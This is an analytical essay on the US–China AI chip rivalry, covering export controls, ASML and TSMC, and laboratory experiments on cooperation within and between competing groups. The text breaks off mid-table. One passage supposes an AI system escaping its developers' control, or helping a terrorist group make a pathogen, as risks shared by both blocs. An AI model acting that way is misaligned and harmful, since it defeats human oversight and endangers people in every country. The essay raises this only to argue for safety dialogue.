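# Allied coordination and safety dialogue in the United States–China AI rivalry: a test of what experiments on group competition predict

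## The two blocs, the chip supply chain and the claim to be tested

The United States and China are competing to build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems and to control the hardware they run on. Each needs help from others. The United States wants the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan to keep advanced chips and chipmaking machines away from Chinese buyers, while China wants its firms and provinces to replace those foreign goods with domestic ones. The two governments also have some reason to talk, because part of the danger from advanced AI would affect both countries.

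Psychologists and economists have long used laboratory games to study competition between groups. People whose group competes with another often give more to their own group, and they favour insiders over outsiders. Applied to the AI rivalry, the claim is that competition between the blocs raises cooperation within each bloc and lowers cooperation between them. It could easily fail, because governments face different stakes from students playing for small sums. Testing it requires some knowledge of which countries make what in the chip supply chain, and of what a country gives up when it stops selling.

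### Chips and the machines that make them

Training a large AI model means repeating simple arithmetic an enormous number of times on thousands of chips at once. Ordinary processors are too slow for this, so developers use graphics processing units and similar specialised chips. The American firm Nvidia is the leading designer of these chips but does not manufacture them.

*Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, divides an AI chip into three components. The logic die does the calculations, and TSMC of Taiwan fabricates it. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) stores data and feeds it to the logic die at high speed. SK Hynix and Samsung of South Korea and Micron of the United States make it. Advanced packaging, which TSMC also does, joins logic and memory on a thin layer of silicon. Four American designers (Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon) took nearly all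 the world's HBM in the second half of 2025, but only about 11% of leading-edge logic capacity over 2024 and 2025. By the end of 2025, memory made up about two thirds of their spending on components. A country that can make good logic dies but cannot get HBM cannot build chips like Nvidia's, so South Korea matters here as well as Taiwan.

The chip factories depend in turn on machines from a few suppliers. Lithography machines print circuit patterns with light, deposition tools lay down thin films of material, and etching tools carve the pattern in. The most advanced lithography uses extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and only the Dutch firm ASML builds these machines. Each is roughly the size of a bus and costs $150 million, according to a description cited in Lin's *Beyond TSMC and EUV*. ASML has never shipped an EUV machine to China, as Stanciuc (2026) notes in *Dutch government pushes back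 on US MATCH Act*.

Deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines are the next most advanced, and the best of them, the immersion type, are the most advanced lithography machines that China can buy. ASML makes most of these and Nikon of Japan makes the rest, about 9% in the data from around 2021 that Lin uses. SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, reportedly used DUV machines to make seven-nanometre chips for phones from Huawei, the Chinese telecoms company that also designs the Ascend line of AI chips.

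Japan's hold on the supply chain is less well known than the Dutch one. Before a lithography machine can print on a wafer, another machine must coat it with a light-sensitive layer. Two Japanese firms, Tokyo Electron and Screen, supplied 96% of these coating machines in the same data. American firms are strongest in deposition and dry etching tools, where CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, put their shares of the 2024 market at 61% and 59%, with Japan second in both. In lithography the Netherlands had 79% and Japan 17%. Chinese toolmakers had 7% in deposition and 11% in dry etching, but only 4% even in an older type of lithography machine used for legacy chips. CSET's update with 2025 data still lists lithography among China's weakest segments.

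So no single country, including the United States, could equip a leading-edge chip factory by itself. If the United States wants to keep China from building one, it needs the other countries' cooperation.

### Export controls and the foreign direct product rule

An export control is a rule that forbids the sale of listed goods or services abroad or requires a licence for it. Licensing lets a government decide case by case how much trade to allow without changing the rule. In the United States, the Bureau of Industry and Security, an agency of the Commerce Department, makes these decisions.

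The agency can restrict sales of a technology, such as chips above a set level of performance, or sales to particular buyers. Its Entity List names foreign firms and persons, including Huawei and SMIC, that sellers may supply only with a licence. Both kinds of control have gaps, and the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025) gives an example of each. Nvidia and AMD designed chips for China that fell just under the performance limits. Huawei sold its Honor business to a Chinese government consortium, and because the agency never listed Honor, the new company could again buy American technology.

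Neither kind of control would ordinarily cover a machine that leaves the Netherlands or a chip that leaves Taiwan. For those Washington has the foreign direct product rule, which extends US export controls to foreign-made goods produced with US technology. The law-journal comment *Out of Control* breaks the rule into three tests:

- what the foreign product is;
- which American technology went into making the product, or into the factory that made it;
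- where the product is going, and to whom.

The test about American technology is easy to meet. If an essential machine in a foreign factory is the product of controlled US technology, everything the factory makes can meet it. American firms dominate deposition equipment, and in Lin's data they had 96% of the market for chip-design software, so practically every advanced chip meets the test. For certain firms on the Entity List, the US government has also dropped the test about the product, so very little falls outside the rule.

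The case of Seagate, a disk-drive maker incorporated in Ireland, shows how far this goes. Seagate sent machines to its factories in Singapore, which was legal. The factories used them to coat parts of hard disks, and Seagate sold the finished drives to Huawei. Most customers could buy the drives without a licence, but the sale to Huawei broke US law because Huawei was on the list and controlled American technology had gone into the machines.

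*Out of Control* argues that a rule this broad probably violates international law, or soon will. Allied governments dislike it because they want to set their own export rules. According to Stanciuc, the Dutch foreign ministry called such extraterritorial measures "unacceptable between partners" when it objected to a bill in Congress.

All this makes allied behaviour harder to interpret. When a Dutch or Taiwanese firm stops selling to China, its government may be cooperating with Washington, or the firm may simply be obeying an American law it cannot risk breaking. Some cases fall between the two. *Understanding the Biden Administration's Updated Export Controls*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, explains that when the United States widened the rule in December 2024, it offered exemptions to countries such as Japan and the Netherlands that adopted matching controls. A government that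 accepts such an offer is making a choice, but if it refuses, the American control applies to the same goods.

### Who pays for a slower rival

A public good is something all members of a group enjoy whether or not they contributed to it. If the allies agree that slower progress in China's chip industry would make them safer, then it is a public good for them. Every ally gets the extra safety, including those that gave up nothing.

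The financial cost is spread much less evenly. ASML had €32.7 billion in sales in 2025, according to its *Annual Report 2025*, and nearly a third of that, about €10 billion, came from China. Caixin Global's *ASML Expects China Revenue Drop Following Backlog-Fueled Surge* (2026) reports that the company expects China's share to fall to about 20% in 2026. If the Dutch government banned all of these sales, the United States, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan would share the gain in security, but the Dutch would bear nearly all of the financial loss.

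Suppose, using made-up numbers, that slowing China is worth 3 to each of five allies, and that one of them would have to stop selling to China to achieve it, at a loss of 10. Together the allies would gain 15 and lose 10, so as a group they should do it. The seller alone would gain 3 and lose 10, so it should not stop unless the others compensate it or it also cares about their gains. Each ally would most like another to bear the loss. Enjoying a public good while leaving others to pay for it is called free riding.

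Competition between allied suppliers makes this worse. If the Netherlands stopped selling immersion DUV machines and Japan did not, Nikon could pick up some of the orders. The Dutch would lose sales, and China would lose less than the Dutch intended. EUV machines don't have this problem because only ASML makes them, so the Dutch can stop sales alone. I therefore expect free riding mainly in goods that several allies sell.

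Like the Dutch, Japanese and American toolmakers have money at stake in China, so American companies lose sales too when Washington tightens export controls. Tokyo Electron drew more than 40% of its fiscal 2025 revenue from Chinese customers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chip tool makers posted record 2025 revenues while margins slipped*. The American toolmakers Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA together took in nearly $19 billion from China in fiscal 2025, over 30% of revenue for each, according to index.vn's *China’s imports of semiconductor manufacturing equipment rise from Southeast Asia*, which cites Nikkei Asia.

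Some people doubt that the controls improve safety. ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, says that tighter limits would speed up China's development of competing machines (Zhang, 2026, *ASML calls US restrictions on DUV sales to China counterproductive*). Dassen has an obvious interest in saying so, but CSET, which doesn't sell the machines, also thinks the controls have almost certainly raised demand for Chinese tools. The test requires only that a member give something up for an aim its bloc shares, whether or not the aim is wise. But a government that refuses because it expects the policy to backfire is not free riding, though it can look that way from outside.

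### The claim in two parts

Parochial cooperation benefits members of one's own group and is withheld from outsiders, whether or not it harms them. Allied export controls are a harsh example, since the allies' gain comes from China's loss. A milder example is when a Chinese chipmaker buys a domestic machine even though a better foreign one is available, which helps a Chinese supplier improve.

If the claim is right, members of each bloc will bear more costs of this kind for one another as the rivalry intensifies, and the two blocs will cooperate less with each other, including in their exchanges on AI risks. Either prediction could hold without the other. The allies could work together more closely while Washington and Beijing held productive talks, or they could quarrel over export sales while the talks collapsed. Each prediction therefore needs its own evidence, such as sales forgone for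 the first and meetings held for the second.

The prediction about dealings between the blocs is the one that bears on AI safety. Some AI risks are threats from one side to the other. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule on chips and data centres abroad, lists several, including cyber-espionage and more effective weapons. Withholding chips is at least a coherent response to those threats. It does much less to address an AI system that escapes its developers' control, or one that helps a terrorist group make a pathogen, because the damage could reach both blocs wherever it began.

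Protection against such accidents and misuse is a public good for the two blocs together. Each side can free ride here as well. If one slows down to test its systems, the other gets part of the safety and can use the time to catch up. An agreement would help, but reaching one takes some dialogue. If the claim is right, the rivalry that pulls allies together also makes that dialogue harder to keep going.

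### Who belongs to each bloc

The American bloc consists of the United States and the allies whose firms matter to the chip supply chain. CSIS's *Clues to the U.S.-Dutch-Japanese Semiconductor Export Controls Deal* names the Netherlands, Japan and Taiwan as the top three partners the export-control policy needs. South Korea belongs with them because it makes memory chips. Taiwan has no defence treaty with Washington, but this report includes it in the bloc because TSMC is based there.

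The Chinese bloc consists of China, including its firms and local governments. It is hard to compare with the allied bloc because a Chinese province or state-owned chipmaker has far less room to refuse Beijing than the Dutch cabinet has to refuse Washington. Joint effort in China is therefore weaker evidence of willing cooperation than joint effort among the allies.

Singapore, Malaysia and the Gulf states are harder to place in either bloc because they buy advanced American chips but also trade heavily with China. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which Washington never enforced, came close to an official list of American partners. According to the Congressional Research Service, the rule exempted 18 partner countries from licensing, limited computing power for most of the world, and set a presumption of denial for China, Russia and North Korea. Singapore, Malaysia and the Gulf states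 were all in the middle group.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's rule of November 2026 formally rescinded that scheme but did not move these countries closer to the core. It requires licences for advanced chips bound for Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil because the chips could end up elsewhere. Companies with American headquarters are exempt if they meet reporting requirements. The rule also restores licence requirements for several older country groups (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026), one of which includes the Gulf states.

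Malaysia and Singapore are growing sources of China's chipmaking tool imports, according to index.vn, while direct shipments from the United States fell to about $2 billion. The three American toolmakers earned nearly $19 billion in China, which suggests that much of their equipment ships from factories in other countries. American companies probably make some of the sales that reach China through Southeast Asia.

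How these countries are classified can change the result of the test. A Singaporean government that tolerates chip smuggling is free riding on its allies if Singapore belongs to the American bloc, but if Singapore is an outsider, the smuggling is a gap in enforcement and is weak evidence about cooperation among members. The cleaner choice is to count only the United States, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan as the American bloc, then check whether adding Singapore, Malaysia or the Gulf states changes the result.

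## What experiments show about cooperation within competing groups

Economists often study free riding with the public goods game. Each member of a small group receives some money and decides privately how much to put into a common pot. The experimenter enlarges the pot and splits it equally among all members, including any who gave nothing. Researchers measure the effect of rivalry by comparing groups that play alone with groups that compete against each other.

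### A worked example

Suppose four players receive 10 tokens each, and every token in the pot returns 0.4 tokens to each of the four. The group gets back 1.6 tokens for each one it puts in, so it does best if everyone gives everything, which leaves each player with 16 tokens instead of 10. But the giver gets back only 0.4 of each token given and so loses 0.6. If three players give everything and the fourth gives nothing, the three end with 12 tokens each and the free rider with 22. A player who cares only about money gives nothing, whatever the others do.

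Suppose a second group of four plays the same game, and each member of the group with the larger pot wins a prize of 10 tokens. Giving a token still costs the giver 0.6, but it may also raise the group's chance of winning. If it raises that chance by 0.06, it adds 0.06 × 10 = 0.6 to the giver's expected prize, which exactly covers the loss. If it raises the chance by more, giving increases even a selfish player's expected earnings.

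How much one token matters depends on how close the contest is. Suppose the first group expects to put in about 20 tokens and thinks its rivals' total is equally likely to be any whole number from 15 to 24. One more token beats one more of those ten totals, so it raises the chance of winning by 0.10 and is worth giving. If the rivals' total could be anything from 0 to 40, one more token adds only about 0.024, and a selfish player keeps it. A selfish player also keeps the token if one group is hopelessly behind.

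A player who cares about the rest of the group needs much less encouragement to contribute. All four members win the prize, so raising the chance of winning by 0.024 is worth about 1 token to the group, on top of the 1.6 tokens that the pot returns. The prize therefore gives selfish players a private reason to contribute and strengthens the reason loyal players already had. If contributions rise, we can't tell from the rise alone which kind of player caused it.

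### Experiments in which rivalry raised contributions

In *Constructive Intergroup Competition as a Solution to the Free Rider Problem*, Erev, Bornstein and Galili (1993) tested the idea outside the laboratory with teams of orange pickers. Pickers could free ride by slacking and sharing in what their teammates picked. Competition between the teams reduced the slacking.

Bornstein and Erev (1994), in *The Enhancing Effect of Intergroup Competition on Group Performance*, reviewed laboratory and real-life experiments on competition between groups. In the laboratory version, identical players made a single yes-or-no choice. In the real-life version, orange pickers who differed from one another decided continuously how much effort to make. The effect appeared in both, so it does not depend on the artificial simplicity of the laboratory game. But a contest between teams also gives each picker a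 private reason to work harder, so the orange-picking experiment can't separate the effect of loyalty from that of incentives. Bornstein and Erev concluded from another experiment that at least part of the effect comes from people's motivation and not from the change in payoffs.

Bornstein and Ben-Yossef (1994) made that separation more cleanly, in a game they called the intergroup prisoner's dilemma. Dengler and Mahl, in *Experimentvorstellung*, a German seminar presentation, set out the rules. Two teams of three play against each other. Each player receives 5 Israeli shekels and either keeps them or gives them up for the team. Every member of a team then receives a bonus:

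- 9 shekels if both teams have the same number of contributors;
- 3 shekels more for each contributor by which the team is ahead, up to 18;
- 3 shekels less for each contributor by which it is behind, down to 0.

A player who contributes gives up 5 shekels and gets back 3, losing 2 whatever anyone else does. The contribution adds 9 shekels to the team's bonuses and takes 9 from the other team's, so it leaves the six players together 5 shekels worse off. Each player ends with 14 shekels if all six keep their money, but only 9 if all six contribute.

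The control was an ordinary social dilemma in a single group, with the same private cost of contributing and no rival. Ninety male students at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem took part in cohorts of six. Five cohorts played the competitive game, and ten were split between two versions of the control. Participants could not talk to one another. The average contribution score was 5.47 in the competitive game and 2.37 and 3.07 in the two controls, so competition roughly doubled cooperation.

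A selfish player would contribute nothing in either game, so self-interest does not explain the difference. Loyalty might, but players in the competitive game also reported in questionnaires that they expected more people to contribute, both on their own team and on the other. Many people give when they think others will, so some of the students may have been responding to that expectation more than to loyalty. The sample is also small, since only 30 people played the competitive game.

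*Between-group competition and human cooperation* (Puurtinen and Mappes, 2008) used a larger sample and also examined emotions. The experimenters put 192 Finnish students into groups of four and gave each student 20 money units per round. They doubled whatever the group contributed and divided it equally, so students lost half a unit on each unit they contributed. In the competitive version, they also paired the groups at random. The group that earned more received twice the difference in earnings, and the other group lost the same amount.

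With these numbers, the competition cancels the cost of giving. One more unit in the pot raises the group's total earnings by 1, which improves its result in the contest by 2, or 0.5 for each of the four members. The giver loses 0.5 in the public goods game and gains 0.5 in the contest, so a selfish player would have no reason to prefer giving or keeping.

Every student played ten rounds of each version, and half started with the competitive one. They earned an average of 333 units with competition and 251 without. Gains and losses in the contest cancel out across groups, so these earnings imply average contributions of about 13 out of 20 units per round with competition and 5 without. Contributions fell over the ten rounds without competition, as they usually do in public goods games, but stayed nearly constant with it. The experimenters reshuffled the groups after every round, so nobody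 could build a reputation or take revenge on a free rider.

The students also reported more anger at group members who gave less than they did when their groups competed, by 14.2 points on a 100-point scale, and slightly more guilt about earning more than the others, by 4.9 points. Puurtinen and Mappes take this as a sign of emotional mechanisms that promote cooperation when groups are in conflict. The payoffs suggest a simpler explanation for at least some of the effect. People may have been angrier because free riding did twice as much damage under competition. A player who held back one unit cost each of the other three 0.5 units without competition and 1 unit with it, because the group then also did worse in the contest.

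Nor does the large rise in giving require much loyalty. Once giving costs nothing, even a faint wish to help the group is enough.

### A larger test of the intergroup dilemma

Bornstein and Ben-Yossef's result matters most for the claim about loyalty, because giving cost a player the same in their game with or without competition. *Social Motives in Intergroup Conflict*, by Weisel and Zultan, reports a similar game with 444 participants in Jena, Germany. A contribution cost 50 units and gave 30 to each of the three members of the group, including the contributor, who therefore lost 20. In the competitive version, it also took 30 from each member of the other group.

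When the instructions presented the payoffs as a comparison between the groups, as in the original experiment, 41.7% of players contributed with a rival and 38.3% without one. The difference is not statistically significant. Weisel and Zultan did find the original effect among the more pro-social participants, who gave up more of their own money for others in a separate task. They suggest that the Israeli sample contained more such people, which is plausible but can't be checked because Bornstein and Ben-Yossef didn't measure it.

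Weisel and Zultan also tested the effects of facing harm and being able to inflict it separately, by letting only one group harm the other. In the group that could suffer harm but not inflict it, 60.4% contributed. In the group that could inflict harm but not suffer it, 37.5% did, about the same as with no conflict. Being exposed to a threat, rather than being able to harm a rival, made people cooperate more.

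How the experimenters described the threat mattered even more. Other participants faced the same payoffs, but their instructions described the harm each contribution did to individual people. In this version, conflict reduced cooperation from 41.7% without a rival to 22.2% with one. Among players who could suffer harm but not inflict it, only 26.3% contributed. Weisel and Zultan conclude that people do what is good for the group when they see the group as the target, and look after themselves when they feel personally threatened.

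### Is a rival necessary?

In most contests, a group has a target to beat, because it must contribute more than its rival to win. Jordan, Jordan and Rand (2017), in *No unique effect of intergroup competition on cooperation*, tested whether people respond to the rival or only to the target. They recruited 2,828 people online for four studies and assigned them to groups of ten. Each person received 30 cents and decided once how much to contribute. The experimenters doubled the contributions and divided them equally among the ten, so contributors got back only 0.2 cents for each cent they gave.

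The control condition offered no extra prize. In the competitive condition, each member of the group that contributed more than its opponent won an extra 10 cents, and the other group won nothing. A third condition offered the same prize for contributing more than an earlier group had, without affecting that group's earnings. From the second study on, Jordan and colleagues added a final condition, in which a group won the prize by contributing more than a randomly chosen benchmark. In the fourth study, the prize was only a label, "gold-star contributor". The table gives the average share of their money that people contributed.

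| Study | No target | Beat a competing group | Beat an earlier group's total | Beat a random benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52% | 65% | 70% | not tested |
| 2 | 54% | 72% | 75% | 71% |
| 3 | 59% | 74% | 69% | 72% |
| 4 (label only) | 58% | 71% | 72% | 72% |

Competition raised contributions by 13 to 18 percentage points in every study, which supports the basic finding. But targets without a competitor worked equally well. With the four studies combined, Jordan and colleagues had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 5 points between competition and the other targets, and they found none. The only difference was that competition also lowered people's regard for outsiders.

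Jordan and colleagues explain the increase partly by self-interest, since a contribution can help its giver win the prize. This is unlikely to be the main reason. Individual contributions had a standard deviation of about 12 cents, so the total for a group of ten was hard to predict to within 30 or 40 cents. On a rough calculation, one extra cent raised the chance of winning by about one percentage point at most, even in a close contest. That is worth about 0.1 cents to the giver, who loses 0.8 cents. People may have overestimated their influence on the result, but the label in the fourth study was worth no money and had the same effect. It seems more likely that people like their group to reach a goal.

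In their 2018 commentary on *No unique effect of intergroup competition on cooperation*, Majolo and Romero object that every competition in nature has a threshold. A red deer stag, for example, needs bigger antlers than his opponents, however large theirs are. Majolo and Romero therefore see little point in separating competition from thresholds when studying how cooperation evolved. This is a fair point about evolution, but it doesn't help much in explaining why a particular group cooperated. Many thresholds don't involve a rival, so a group that worked hard to meet one may have done so without any competition.

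The target explanation also fits some experiments better than others. Neither Puurtinen and Mappes nor Bornstein and Ben-Yossef used a prize that a group won by reaching a threshold. In both studies, payoffs changed steadily with the gap between the groups. In Puurtinen and Mappes's study, the fall in the private cost of giving explains much of the increase in cooperation. In Bornstein and Ben-Yossef's study, the private cost stayed the same, so loyalty or expectations about others are the most likely causes, but Weisel and Zultan could reproduce that result only among pro-social people. Competition therefore often raises cooperation within groups, but the evidence that rivalry itself is the cause is considerably weaker.

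### Competition as an evolutionary explanation

Some researchers take these experiments as evidence that people evolved to cooperate because cooperative groups defeated selfish ones. Evolutionary simulations from 2024 give reason to doubt that competition between groups could have produced cooperation by itself. Each simulated population had 40 groups of 24 individuals, who could give some of their own resources to a partner, who received double the amount. More successful strategies spread, and groups sometimes competed, with the winner replacing the loser.

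In the simulations, group competition alone produced cooperation within groups only under a narrow set of conditions. Movement between groups had to be rare, or the groups became too similar for competition to select among them. The richer group had to be very likely to win. The gains from cooperation also had to stay in the group until the contest, which did not happen when members moved away first and took their gains with them. Repeated dealings between the same partners did not sustain cooperation on their own either. When the simulations combined repeated dealings within groups with competition between groups, cooperation survived under a much wider range of conditions.

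The same research included an experiment with two peoples in the Western Highlands of Papua New Guinea, the Ngenika and the Perepka. Each player received 5 kina, about half a labourer's daily wage at the high end. The first player could transfer some of it to a partner, the partner could send something back, and the experimenter doubled both transfers. Players gave more to partners from their own group. They also tended to return more than they had received to a partner from their own group, and less to an outsider. The combined simulations predicted this pattern.

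None of this contradicts the laboratory results, which concern how living people react when an experimenter sets up a contest. The experiment in Papua New Guinea involved no contest, and nobody could remember hostilities between the two groups, so it is evidence of favouritism towards insiders but provides little evidence about the effect of rivalry. The simulations do undermine a common argument for expecting the laboratory effect everywhere, which is that humans evolved it through competition between groups. They also suggest looking at how often a group's members deal with one another, as well as how strong their rival is.

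### When the effect appears

The experiments that found an effect share several features. Most of these experiments never varied those features, so they may not be necessary for the effect.

Contributions are easy to see and count. In Puurtinen and Mappes's experiment, players learned after every round what each group member had given and how the two groups compared, so they could tell who was free riding and whether the contest was close. This information isn't strictly necessary, since Jordan and colleagues' participants decided once without seeing anyone else's choice. It also isn't enough to keep contributions high. Goren and Bornstein, in *The Effects of Intragroup Communication on Intergroup Cooperation*, had 120 students play the intergroup dilemma for 60 rounds with full information about every choice. Players contributed 25% of the time without discussion and 63% of the time when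 members of each team could talk to one another. On average, contributions fell over the course of the game in both cases.

The averages in that experiment hide large differences between sessions. In four of the ten sessions with discussion, both teams eventually stopped contributing altogether, which is the best outcome for all six players. In three others, nearly everyone ended up contributing. Low contributions can therefore mean either that a group has failed to organise itself or that two well-organised groups have stopped competing.

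If the group wins, its members also win equal amounts, so they have no reason to quarrel about dividing the prize. In most of the games, everyone starts with the same money and loses the same amount by giving, so no single player has to contribute for the whole group. The orange pickers differed in ability, and their case suggests that moderate differences don't eliminate the effect. But none of these experiments tested a group in which one member had to make nearly all the contributions to a benefit that everyone enjoyed.

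Finally, players in these games cannot sell their tokens to the other group. A free rider keeps the money, which leaves the other group no stronger. In the worked example, suppose one token changes the chance of winning by 0.07. A player who keeps the token has 1, while a player who gives it gets 0.4 from the pot and 0.7 in expected prize money, or 1.1 in total, so giving is the better choice. If the rival group could buy the token for 2 tokens and add it to its own pot, selling would lower the seller's expected prize by 0.7 and leave 1.3, so a selfish player would sell.

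Selling the token to the rival is the worst of the three choices for the group. Giving the token is worth 4.4 to the four members together, keeping it is worth 1, and selling it loses them 0.8. Yet competition did not weaken the temptation to sell, because the rival was the buyer. The standard experiments leave out the option of selling to the rival, which a government faces when its firms can export to the other bloc.

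### Telling changed incentives from group loyalty

The most direct method is to calculate what a contribution is worth to the contributor, with and without the rival. In *A New Solution for the Moral Hazard Problem in Team Production*, the team that contributes less pays the team that contributes more, in proportion to the gap. If the payment is large enough, each individual earns the most by contributing fully, whatever the others do. Contributions came close to the maximum, and this did not require any loyalty. At the other extreme, contributing in Bornstein and Ben-Yossef's game lost the player 2 shekels with or without a rival.

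Another method is to keep the rival but remove the stakes. Bornstein, Gneezy and Nagel (1999), in *The effect of intergroup competition on group coordination*, did this with 210 students in Spain. Groups of seven played ten rounds of a game in which each player chose an effort level from 1 to 7 and everyone's earnings depended on the lowest choice in the group. Players gain nothing from free riding in this game, but any effort above the group's minimum is wasted. When the group with the higher minimum won and the other group earned nothing, players chose 5.3 on average. They chose 3.6 without competition, and 3.5 when they could see the other group's result but it didn't affect their earnings. Knowing the rival's result had no effect on its own, so the difference came from the stakes.

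Jordan and colleagues' design adds a further check by removing the rival while keeping the stakes. If people contribute just as much to reach an ordinary target, the rivalry didn't cause their contributions, though they may well care about their group.

Outside the laboratory, observers can rarely remove the rival or the stakes, so they have to use the first method. In the worked example, a player who gives up a token and expects 1.4 back because the contest is close makes a good investment. If the token barely affects the contest and the player expects only 0.64 back, money doesn't explain the choice. Loyalty might explain it, but so might pressure from other members, a promise of later repayment or a mistaken belief about the odds. An observer has to rule out these other explanations before attributing the choice to loyalty.

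## What experiments show about dealings between rival groups

Another part of the claim is that rivalry lowers cooperation between groups. Experiments on giving within groups can't settle this, because in many of them players can't help their own group without hurting the other. In Bornstein and Ben-Yossef's intergroup prisoner's dilemma, each contribution takes money from the other team. A player who contributes may care about teammates or may want to beat the rivals, and one who only cares about teammates might also be willing to cooperate with the rivals.

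### Helping insiders without harming outsiders

Halevy, Bornstein and Sagiv (2008), in *"In-group love" and "out-group hate" as motives for individual participation*, separated the two motives by adding an option. Each player in two groups of three receives some money. Players can keep it, put it in a pool that helps their own group, or put it in a pool that helps their group just as much and also takes money from the other group.

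Suppose a token is worth 2 shekels to a player who keeps it, and either pool pays 1 shekel to every member of the player's group. The table shows what happens to one token under these illustrative numbers.

| Choice | The player | Two teammates together | Three rivals together | All six |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the token | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Help own group | 1 | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| Help own group and harm the rivals | 1 | 2 | −3 | 0 |

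A selfish player keeps the token. A player who cares only about how well their own group does has no reason to prefer either pool, since both pay the group 3. The harmful pool appeals only to someone who wants the rivals to lose money or fall behind.

Players who contributed put nearly everything into the harmless pool. When members of a group could talk before playing, they gave more to the harmless pool, but not to the harmful one. In the intergroup dilemma, discussion more than doubled contributions that hurt the other team. Much of that increase may therefore have come from people who wanted to help their teammates and could not do so without hurting the other team.

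The result has held up fairly well. *Prosociality as a foundation for intergroup conflict* (De Dreu, Fariña and colleagues, 2022) counts more than 20 experiments with this game in the United States, Europe and the Middle East. People also contributed to the harmful pool, but they gave less to it, and the amount varied more between experiments.

### How much people favour insiders

*In-group favoritism in cooperation* (Balliet, Wu and De Dreu, 2014) pooled experiments that compared how people treat members of their own group and outsiders. People cooperated more with members of their own group, by 0.32 standard deviations on average. If choices follow a bell curve, about 63% of choices towards group members are more cooperative than the average choice towards an outsider, compared with 50% if there were no favouritism. This is a small to medium effect, and the two sets of choices overlap heavily.

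The gap was 0.42 in social dilemmas, where each player's earnings depend on what the others do, and 0.19 in games such as the dictator game, where one person divides some money and the other has no say. It was also larger when both players knew each other's group. This suggests that people favour insiders partly because they expect insiders to return the favour. If people favoured insiders only because they liked them, it shouldn't matter much whether the other person could do anything in return.

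Balliet and colleagues also found that the gap comes from favouring insiders, not from treating outsiders especially badly. De Dreu and colleagues report that people withhold cooperation from strangers who belong to neither group about as often as they do from outsiders. This suggests that outsiders mostly miss out on a benefit that insiders get.

If favouritism depends on whom people expect to work with, changing that expectation should reduce it. De Dreu and colleagues describe an experiment in which Misch, Paulus and Dunham assigned children and adults in the United States and Germany to arbitrary groups. Participants who expected to cooperate with the other group instead of their own showed less preference for their own group.

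### When people pay to hurt outsiders

Players in Halevy and colleagues' game may have held back because the other group could hurt them too. Cacault, Goette and colleagues (2015), in *Do we harm others even if we don't need to?*, raise this objection and tested it with 144 people, mostly students, in Lausanne. Everyone played in groups of three for six rounds. In some of the groups, each member received 30 units per round and could keep them or invest them in three projects:

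- Project A doubled the money and split it among the player's group, at the experimenter's expense.
- Project B paid the group exactly the same, but another group paid for the increase.
- Project C destroyed the money, along with an equal amount belonging to the other group.

The victims had done nothing to provoke this and had no way to retaliate. Players put about 9 of their 30 units into project A, 5 into project B and 1 into project C. So about a third of the money they spent helping their own group also hurt outsiders, for no extra gain.

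Many of the players meant to harm the other group. Of the 33 who said they had invested in project B, 12 wanted to harm the other group while helping their own, and 5 mentioned only the harm. Pure spite was rarer, as 30 of the 48 players in these groups said they had never invested in project C. But project C also cost more. A player gave up a whole unit to take one from the victims, compared with only a third of a unit in project B, where the player got the rest back.

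I think this is the best evidence of hostility towards outsiders in the incentivised experiments, so Halevy and colleagues' result doesn't show that people are simply harmless. This evidence applies most directly to a group that can attack safely. The original game is the closer model when both groups can hurt each other, as most serious rivals can.

Being able to retaliate doesn't always keep the peace. In the experiments that De Dreu and colleagues review, players did more harm to outsiders who posed a threat, and several of the experiments traced this to fear. Some players struck first because they expected an attack. A rival's ability to hit back may therefore restrain people who feel safe but provoke those who expect the rival to attack.

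### When players can also help the other group

People who refuse to hurt a rival group will not necessarily cooperate with it. In *Parochial Cooperation in Nested Intergroup Dilemmas Is Reduced When It Harms Out-Groups*, Aaldering, Ten Velden and colleagues (2018) gave players a way to help both groups. Each player in two teams of four received 10 units. A unit was worth 2 to a player who kept it, 1 to each of the team's four members if it went into the team's pool, and 0.5 to each of the eight players if it went into a common pool. In a second version of the game, each unit put into a team's pool also took 0.5 from each member of the other team.

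With these payoffs, a team earns less by helping everyone than by helping only itself. A unit put in the team's pool earns the team 4, while a unit put in the common pool earns the team 2 and its rivals 2.

In two experiments, with 101 and 174 people in the analysis, about 65% of players gave more to their own team's pool than to the common pool, and fewer than 20% did the opposite. On average, players gave about 3 units to their team's pool and 2 to the common pool, and kept the rest. People still favored their own team in a third experiment, where the common pool produced more money in total than the team's pool.

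People contributed less to their team's pool when contributing also hurt the rival team. Contributions fell from 3.72 to 2.75 units in the first experiment and from 3.56 to 2.74 in the second. The drop came from people classified as prosocial because they usually chose, in a separate test, to share money equally with a stranger. People who put their own earnings first gave about the same whether or not their contributions hurt the rivals. If people sacrificed for their group mainly to get ahead of its rivals, contributions should have risen instead.

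Players also gave more to the common pool when they expected their teammates to give more, with correlations of 0.65 and 0.53 in the two experiments. They may have been following what they thought the team would do, but people often assume that others think as they do, so the expectation may not have caused the giving.

Games about harm may understate how readily groups would break off contact with a rival. Other experiments have found that dislike of outsiders plays a larger part when people can express it by withholding help than when they have to inflict a loss, and breaking off contact is closer to withholding help.

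### Preferences among real rivals

*Untangling altruism and parochialism in human intergroup conflict* (Böhm, Glowacki and colleagues, 2025) reports five studies with 1,121 people from groups that, unlike laboratory teams, have a history with each other. The studies measured altruism by having people divide money between themselves and a member of their own group. They measured parochialism separately, by having people divide money between a member of their own group and an outsider, with nothing at stake for themselves. The second measure avoids a problem in earlier work, where a selfish person who gave nothing to anyone could look unprejudiced.

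Universalist people treat insiders and outsiders equally. Weakly parochial people put insiders first but don't mind if outsiders gain, while strongly parochial people want outsiders to lose. Of the 2,156 measurements in the five studies, at least 51% were universalist and 43% were weakly parochial, which leaves at most 6% that could be strongly parochial.

The groups ranged from engineering and business students to people who live with armed conflict:

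| Study | Participants | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 156 German students | The two preferences were fairly stable over two weeks |
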